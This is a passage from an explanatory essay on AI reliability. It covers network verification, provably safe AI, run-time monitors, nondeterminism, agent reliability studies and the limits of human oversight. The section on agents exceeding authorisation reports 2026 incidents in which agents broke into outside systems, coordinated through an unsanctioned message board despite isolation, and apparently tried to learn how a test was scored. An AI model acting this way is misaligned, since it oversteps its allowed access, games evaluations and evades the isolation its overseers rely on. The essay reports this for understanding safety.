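| Inactive | Inactive | x from −1 to 0 | y = 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | x from 0 to 1 | y = x | 1 |
| Active | Active | x from 1 to 2 | y = 2 − x | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | None | – | – |

So y never exceeds 1, and the requirement holds. If the limit had been 0.9, the same check would have produced a counterexample, x = 1.

Splitting on h₂ alone would have been enough. If h₂ is inactive, x and h₁ are both at most 1. If h₂ is active, x is at least 1, so h₁ must be active too. *Reluplex* avoids unnecessary splits like the one on h₁. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm lets a unit's input and output be inconsistent while it looks for a solution, then corrects the inconsistency.

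*Reluplex* tests its method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The prototype consists of 45 networks of 300 units each. Every network has five inputs, which describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. One requirement is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. These networks were about ten times as large as those earlier methods could handle.

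Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. One test has 186 questions about ACAS Xu. In the original work, some of these took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the requirement held in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

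The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, first encloses each uncertain unit between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. In the small example, h₁ is never above ⅔(x + 1) and h₂ is never below ⅓(x − 1), so

y ≤ ⅔(x + 1) − ⅔(x − 1) = 4/3

This proves the limit of 1.5 without splitting. The tool splits units only when such bounds are too loose. It also proved all 18 requirements tested on an image network with 138 million parameters, although some of the requirements allowed only a single pixel to change.

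Road signs were much harder. The competition included 45 questions about whether small changes to a picture could make a network misread a German sign. The best tool found such a change in 36 cases, and no tool proved any case safe. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are also hard to verify. On two small ones with two or three layers, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 requirements. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but this test contains almost no false statements, so it would not reveal a verifier that wrongly accepts them.

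Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe two networks trained for provable robustness on the same CIFAR-10 task as the *RobustBench* ranking. The better one classified 57.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove that it stayed correct under every permitted change for 35.5%. The ranking's record network scored 73.71%, but it was tested only against a fixed set of attacks. A developer who insists on proof currently has to give up about half of that robust accuracy.

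The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Even a proof about a network relies on a model of how the computer calculates. Many verifiers treat its arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, so a counterexample very close to the limit may appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network.

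### Proofs about the world

A proof that a picture's label stays the same is far from a proof that a powerful AI will not harm anyone. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a way to get the second kind of proof without understanding or verifying the AI itself. The AI would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends meets human requirements. Finding such a proof might take superhuman ability, but a small, trusted program can check it mechanically, and no AI can prove something false, however intelligent it is.

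Tegmark has also suggested extracting what a network has learned and discarding the network. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, he described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool analyzed the network and produced a Python program that did the same thing. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified software, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those that never appeared in training. He called this a toy example. The method works here because addition has a short, exact description, and nobody knows whether most of what a language model does has one.

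*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For a driverless car, the world model might describe how vehicles and pedestrians move, and the specification might limit the chance of a collision. The guarantee would have the form

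P_model(collision) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable probability. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to bear the burden of providing such guarantees, as the builders of other safety-critical systems do.

The main objection is that the proof concerns the model, while the collision would happen in the world. If the model's probability of a collision can differ from the real one by up to δ, the guarantee becomes

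P_world(collision) ≤ ε + δ

A proof that ε is one in a billion is of little use if δ could be one in a thousand. No proof about the model can establish δ, so engineers have to estimate it from observation. Unfamiliar conditions therefore cause the same difficulty for a world model as for a network.

How serious this is depends on the subject. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that modeling biology well enough for a safety proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), says a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. This seems a smaller worry, since Newton's physics remained accurate enough for building bridges after Einstein improved on it. Missing facts about a particular patient or street are a more common problem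 than wrong laws of nature.

Supporters of the approach reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for a range of possibilities, such as any pedestrian speed up to 10 metres per second, and the proof then holds whatever happens within that range. The wider the range, the more often the system has to refuse an action that would have been harmless. Supporters also argue that engineers only need to prove that an AI stays within certain limits, not predict everything it does, and that AI will make proofs much easier to produce. The competition offers some support for the last point, though easier proofs would not reduce δ. The runner-up, a verifier called Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers, and an AI wrote much of its code from a person's instructions.

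The largest public test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme, has changed direction. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, set it up under Dalrymple. ARIA originally said the programme would combine scientific world models with proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that reduces the risks of other AI agents. The goal was quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

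In late 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop the machine learning for this. The reason given in an interview that ARIA (2025) published that November was that many of the necessary capabilities would probably soon arrive anyway, which weakened the case for funding them. The 2026 update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the programme is moving on from Dalrymple's leadership and shifting its applied work towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, it now aims to build open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified products. The agency did not present this as a concession to the critics, but their objection is weakest for software, because a program's text describes its behaviour far more exactly than any model describes a city street.

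### Limiting a component that nobody can predict

Aircraft engineers have a more modest approach, called run-time assurance. They let a complex controller fly the aircraft but add a simple backup controller and a monitor that switches to the backup when necessary. They then need to verify only the backup and the monitor. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in 2001 as a way of "using simplicity to control complexity". One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight-control software and a second controller based on the well-tested control laws of the older 747.

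The guarantee depends on a set of safe states, S, from which the backup can always keep the aircraft out of danger. Before each command takes effect, the monitor checks whether the aircraft will stay out of danger and still be in S at the next check. If so, it lets the command through. If not, the backup takes over. An aircraft that starts in S is therefore in S at every later check, whatever commands the complex controller issues, so the guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand how that controller works.

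Take the requirement that an aircraft must not hit the ground. In a simplified version, the monitor leaves the complex controller in charge only as long as

h > s·t + s²/(2a)

Here h is the aircraft's height, t is the delay before the recovery begins, s is the fastest rate of descent the aircraft could reach during that delay, and a is the upward acceleration during the recovery. The first term is the height lost during the delay and the second is the height lost while pulling up. With a rate of descent of 100 metres per second, a delay of one second and an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, the backup must take over at 225 metres.

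The US Air Force has used a similar system on F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The unpredictable component here is a human pilot, who may have lost consciousness in a tight turn.

The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are right. If damage or a heavy load halves the acceleration to 20 metres per second squared, the recovery needs 350 metres, and a monitor that triggers at 225 metres will act too late. A wrong map or a failed altimeter would also invalidate the guarantee. This is the world-model problem again, but engineers can handle it here because they can measure the few quantities involved and add a margin for error.

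Run-time assurance also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will do its job. A poor controller may trigger the backup so often that the aircraft never reaches its destination. The guarantee doesn't cover dangers the engineers left out of S, so a system that keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground may still let it hit another aircraft.

The approach works best when the learned component chooses actions and other instruments can measure whether those actions are safe. It is harder to apply when the learned component does the measuring. If a network that reads road signs mistakes a 20 for a 70, a monitor can still keep the car within the speed limit recorded on a stored map. But if the 20 sign is a temporary one for roadworks and isn't on the map, the monitor has no independent data to check the network's reading against.

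Engineers can limit which files and accounts a language model can reach, and they can verify the software that enforces those limits. They have no comparable way to define the safe answers to a medical question, so a simple monitor has nothing to check the model's advice against.

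## Does behaviour become more reliable as models become more capable?

When no simple monitor can check a language model's advice, people depend on the model itself to be reliable. Newer models get more answers right than older ones, but they may not behave more consistently or give better warning of their mistakes. Researchers have only recently begun to measure these qualities systematically.

### Variation that engineers can remove

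Some inconsistency has nothing to do with how capable a model is. A language model set to always pick the most likely next word should give the same answer every time it gets the same question, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces this variation to rounding.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

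(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the first line, the computer rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice. In the second, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a large model does billions of additions for each word, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. After that the answers diverge, because the model chooses each word based on the previous ones.

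Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's answers to the same request can vary because the number of requests the server handles together changes. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics chip can do a whole sum by itself, but when it is small, the software splits long sums among several cores to keep them busy, then combines the partial results. The order of addition therefore depends on how many other people are using the service, which looks like chance to any one user. A common explanation had been that the cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated the same large calculation 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical.

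To measure the effect, the lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, though the lab had done little to optimise it.

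LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, has since built on this fix. Other sources of variation remain. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or type of graphics chips can change the answers. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are especially sensitive because a small early difference can lead to a different line of argument and conclusion.

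When a model gives different answers to an identical prompt, that is an engineering problem, and users who accept slower answers can mostly avoid it. But even with this fix, the model may answer differently when somebody rewords the question, and it can repeat the same mistake every time it gets the same prompt.

### Fifteen agents and twelve measures

The most thorough study of reliability so far concerns agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers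 had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers made it always take the likeliest word. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data, and after each task they asked the agent how confident it was of success. From the results they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

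| Group | What the measures cover | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and need similar amounts of time and money | Outcomes varied in all models. Agents chose similar kinds of action each time but changed the order |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, changes of format and rewording | Most models coped well with failures and changes of format. Sensitivity to wording varied widely |
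| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination (whether successes get higher confidence than failures), and a score that combines the two | Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | The newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation |

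The measure of consistent outcomes shows how the researchers tried to separate reliability from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest, at ¼, when p is ½. The score is 1 minus the variance as a share of this maximum:

1 − p(1 − p)/¼ = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in 5 of 10 scores 0.

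Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives average consistency scores between 0.58 and 0.84. These imply that two runs of the same task either both succeeded or both failed about 74% to 90% of the time. The least accurate agent was right only 12.9% of the time but scored 0.84, as high as any other. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

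The results on confidence matter more to someone deciding which answers to check. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the tasks it got wrong. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The most accurate agent on GAIA, which was right 79.2% of the time, had the lowest discrimination of all 15, at 0.57. Another agent was right only 68.5% of the time but scored 0.80. A user who can check only a few answers might well get better results from the second agent.

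### How far reliability lags

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in ability produced only small improvements in reliability. The project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists agents with accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0%, averaged over the two sets of tasks. Their overall reliability scores, which combine the first three groups in the table, range only from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers leave safety out of this score because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

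The two ranges are hard to compare, however, because even weak agents get high reliability scores. An agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent, and most agents had near-perfect scores for coping with tool failures. The distance from a perfect reliability score shrinks from 0.31 for the least reliable agent to 0.13 for the most reliable one, a reduction of more than half.

*New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version of the study, discusses several ways they could be wrong. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt progress will be linear, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

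Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. Their consistency formula partly supports this objection, because an agent with an average success rate of A cannot have a consistency score below (2A − 1)², however its failures are distributed. This minimum is only 0.36 at 80% accuracy but 0.96 at 99%, so very accurate agents must be consistent. They reply that high-stakes unsupervised work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stops mattering, and they don't think agents are on course to reach that level.

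The study needed corrections. Readers noticed that the original consistency formula scored every task as 0 unless all five runs agreed, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded at random. The researchers also found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers from a file stored alongside the task or from public websites, and they blocked access to both. The general trend held after both corrections. The faulty τ-bench tasks had also distorted the results, because an agent that confidently gave a right answer looked overconfident when the answer key was wrong.

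The results are also limited because the researchers used only two sets of tasks and connected the models to tools in just one way for each. A language model judged whether agents had broken the rules, and it may have made mistakes.

### Random errors and systematic ones

A model that always makes the same mistake poses a different problem from one whose wrong answers vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied which kind of error becomes more common as models improve. They wanted to know whether a very capable AI that goes wrong is more likely to pursue an unintended goal consistently or to be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

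They generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

One of their tests was SWE-bench, in which models repair faults in real software and automatic checks show whether each repair works. If a model passes a particular check with probability q, and we count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, then

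bias² = (1 − q)²

variance = q(1 − q)

error = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q) = 1 − q

error-incoherence = q(1 − q)/(1 − q) = q

Error-incoherence is close to 0 for a model that almost always fails a check, because its error is systematic, and 0.9 for a model that passes nine times in ten, because its failures depart from what it usually does.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included software repairs and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. The models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain part of this, because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was more incoherent, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

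The effect of model size depended on task difficulty. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, although this last trend was noisy. On hard questions, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew.

A small artificial experiment gave a similar result. The researchers trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks came closer to that point, but a larger share of their remaining error was scatter. They seem to have learned where the lowest point was before they learned to approach it consistently.

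Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

However, a model's error-incoherence can rise even as its behaviour becomes more consistent. Suppose a model improves from passing a check half the time to passing it nine times in ten. Its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but its Princeton consistency score also rises, from 0 to 0.64, and users would surely prefer the improved version. The finding that larger models are sometimes more incoherent is therefore not evidence that they are less predictable. The finding about long reasoning is more worrying, because there the scatter grew without any gain in accuracy.

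Averaging several independent answers, known as ensembling, reduces random errors but not systematic ones. It divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, a majority vote of five independent answers is right 94% of the time. But if the model is right only 20% of the time, the vote is right just 6% of the time, because the model's usual answer is wrong.

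Agents benefit less from comparing several attempts, because many of their actions are irreversible. An agent can compare five draft emails before it sends one, but comparing attempts doesn't help after it has deleted a file. Letting models reason for longer also reduced incoherence in most cases, but only slightly.

The tests all had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not given the models seriously wrong goals for such tasks. They warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, the resulting bias could come to account for most of its errors as the model becomes more capable.

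### What developers can forecast before training

Developers can forecast a model's average loss on new text fairly well before they train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this loss follows a power law,

loss ∝ N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters. They estimated α at about 0.076, so a model ten times as large should have a loss about 16% lower, provided it also has enough data and computation. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the company accurately predicted that model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation.

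Particular abilities are harder to forecast, partly because many tasks require several steps to all go right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes ten steps with probability p¹⁰. At 80% per step it completes 11% of tasks, at 90% it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported cases of sudden new abilities came from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring.

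If they are right, developers could in principle foresee such jumps by tracking the individual steps. But small errors in the forecast for each step compound over many steps. A developer who expects 95% accuracy per step, give or take three points, must allow for a success rate on a ten-step task anywhere from 43% to 82%. Some trends also reverse. OpenAI reported that larger models had been getting worse at one test, judging whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew at the time, until GPT-4 got it right.

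*Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, the 2023 paper with the six hypothetical cars, proposes a research programme to forecast success on individual tasks. One tool is an assessor, a separate model that learns from a system's past successes and failures. It estimates how likely the system is to succeed at a new task before the system attempts it. The estimate does not rely on the system's own confidence, which the Princeton study found to be a poor guide on some tasks. In 2025 several of the same researchers developed 18 scales for rating what a task demands, such as how much knowledge or reasoning it needs, so that an assessor can compare new tasks with old ones. But because an assessor learns from past results, it too can fail on tasks unlike those it has seen.

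*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, compared successive models in three families, including GPT-4, the newest model tested. The later models were more accurate overall but still made mistakes on tasks people considered easy, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could safely trust them. They avoided fewer questions than the early models, and often gave a wrong answer where an early model would have given none.

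Those models are now obsolete, and the Princeton results suggest that developers have since fixed part of the problem. Recent models' confidence is closer to their actual success rate. On open-ended tasks like GAIA's, however, it is still not clearly a better guide to which answers are wrong.

### When agents exceed their authorisation

The newest models also broke fewer rules in the airline simulation. In 2026, however, agents at leading laboratories went well beyond what anyone had authorised. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its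 models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

METR judged that the main aim of the agents in the Hugging Face attack was to understand how the test was scored. This looks more like reward hacking than random error. It is closer to the bias from badly specified objectives that Hägele and colleagues warned about. A majority vote offers little protection when hundreds of agents make the same choice.

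A handful of incidents can't establish a failure rate without also counting the runs in which agents behaved as intended. Developers also give more capable agents harder tasks and wider access, so serious incidents could become more frequent even if each action became safer.

In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In this case the developer found the problem before release and could withhold the model.

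## Can a human supervisor catch unpredictable failures?

Supervising a system in use is harder than testing it before release. The supervisor has to notice a failure as it happens, know a better response than the system's, and have enough time and power to stop or redirect the system. If a car misreads a speed limit, for example, the driver can correct the error only if he has seen the sign and can override the car.

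Psychologists were studying people in this position long before neural networks steered cars, and much of what they found is discouraging.

### Watching for something that almost never happens

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the basic difficulty with human supervision in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to an operator, who mostly watches and takes over when something goes wrong. But after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the plant, and then asked who would notice if the alarm failed.

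People are also worse at finding things they are actively looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only about one in a hundred did. Searchers seem to give up sooner when they rarely find anything. This low-prevalence effect disappeared in some laboratory tasks once people could correct their last answer, so hasty key presses may explain part of it, but it persisted with realistic X-ray images of luggage. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also found it in trained security officers, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

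The effect may be even stronger for very rare targets. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of this gap may exist because the rare ones were harder to see.

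A more reliable machine can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching failures. Suppose the miss rates from the 2005 experiment apply to someone checking a machine's work. If the machine fails in 100 of 1,000 cases, the supervisor misses 16 failures, or 16%. If engineers reduce the failures to 10, the supervisor misses three, or 30%. Far fewer failures get through in total, so this is no reason to prefer the less reliable machine. But a manager who saw the supervisor catch 84% of failures may expect that rate to continue, and let the machine work where a failure does more harm.

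People also tend to rely on the machine's own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice when it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. The aid failed to report certain events. Students using it noticed only 59% of those events, compared with 97% for students without it.

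### Seeing the danger and waiting for the car

A supervisor who notices a problem may still not act if they expect the machine to deal with it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues demonstrated this in three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track near Gothenburg (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues describe two of these experiments, with 76 drivers, in detail in a follow-up, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

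Each driver supervised a Volvo that appeared to drive itself at up to 70 kilometres per hour but was controlled by a safety driver in the back seat. The researchers had told the drivers that the system had limits and might not handle objects in the lane, and that they could steer or brake at any time. The car followed another vehicle almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then that vehicle changed lanes, revealing either a garbage bag or a stationary balloon car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver.

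Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. They were looking at it, but about half never tried to steer. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. Almost all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust in the automation, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. The researchers asked about trust only after the event, so the crash may have influenced the answers. The drivers also knew they were in an experiment on a track without traffic, which may have made them less careful than they would be on a road. But they had received clearer instructions than most car buyers do, and half an hour of good performance was enough to override those instructions.

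The supervisors in this test could act but had very little time. Louw et al. (2016) recommend that an automated car direct the driver's attention to a hazard at least six seconds before a collision. When researchers gave drivers a system that prompted them to take over before the same event, nobody crashed. But such a warning can only help if the system detects that it is about to fail, and the assisted car in the Volvo test would not have detected the object. To warn its driver, it would have needed a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which engineers still find hard to build.

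People who review AI-written work can usually stop and think, but the volume may leave them little time for each item. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an eight-month study of a US technology company, where generative AI raised productivity but also brought mental fatigue and weaker decisions.

### Knowing better than the machine

A supervisor who notices a questionable output still has to judge whether it is wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

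People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended mainly on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from the same research group, with the same interface and equally accurate AI, show the difference:

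| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong in 27 of 100 cases in each task. People must have corrected at least 17 of those errors in the bird task to reach 90% accuracy. In the hotel review task, they replaced right answers with wrong ones at least four more times than they corrected errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

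This weakens the case for having people supervise systems that outperform them. But the experiments varied widely, and their scores do not measure whether people prevented the most harmful mistakes. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if they stop rare errors that would kill someone. The experiments also predate today's models, which outperform people on more tasks.

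*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments on what happens when people can ask a chatbot for answers. Participants were given seven questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

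In the first experiment, with 359 people, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

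The 79.8% probably overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot. Many would have given the tempting answer without help, and those who consulted the chatbot may have been the ones who were stuck. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because it compares randomly assigned groups. Nobody asked these people to supervise the chatbot or warned them it might be wrong, so a professional reviewer might do better.

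Wrong advice from AI can mislead experts too. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice in three of six cases scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those who received only correct advice. No group worked without advice, so part of that difference comes from losing good advice rather than from being misled.

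Supervision can also erode the skills it depends on. Bainbridge pointed out that skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator may lose them after years of monitoring. Yet operators are likely to have to take over in unusual situations, which demand more skill than normal. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the same skills. A possible modern example comes from Polish clinics that introduced AI for finding growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Differences between the two groups of patients may explain some of the decline.

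### When pressing the button means nothing

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died. Its software followed fixed rules and did not learn, but the operator's role was much like that of someone who approves an AI's actions. In a Military Times opinion article, the engineer Mikey Dickerson writes that the machine often halted with poorly explained error messages, and the operator had to press P to proceed. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to pressing P many times a day.

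Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the Therac-25 radiation therapy accidents in 1993. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The screen indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation, so the operator pressed P to proceed with the treatment. In fact he had already received a massive overdose, and she gave him another. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she couldn't see or hear that he was in pain.

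The Therac-25 operator had the time and the power to stop the treatment, but the machine gave her no usable evidence that she should. The accident also shows that frequent warnings can be as harmful as none. The operators Bainbridge described lost concentration because nothing happened, while the Therac-25's operators learned to ignore messages that nearly always turned out to be harmless. An AI agent that asks permission for every small action may well train its users to stop paying attention to its requests.

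People who have an override also may not be allowed to use it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

A person who has responsibility but little real control may be blamed for failures they could not have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility when a complex system fails. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to handle a situation they had rarely practised. The pilots made serious errors, but blaming only them overlooks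 how automation had left them unprepared.

Ben Green extended this criticism to public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He thinks such policies can do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for it. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case.

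Vaccaro and colleagues did find that, on average, people with AI outperformed people alone, so a government may still improve human decisions by adding an algorithm. But this doesn't show that the people catch the algorithm's mistakes, which is what Green wants agencies to demonstrate.

### Which designs help

Supporters of human oversight can reply that most of these failures come from badly designed jobs. The evidence supports some remedies much better than others.

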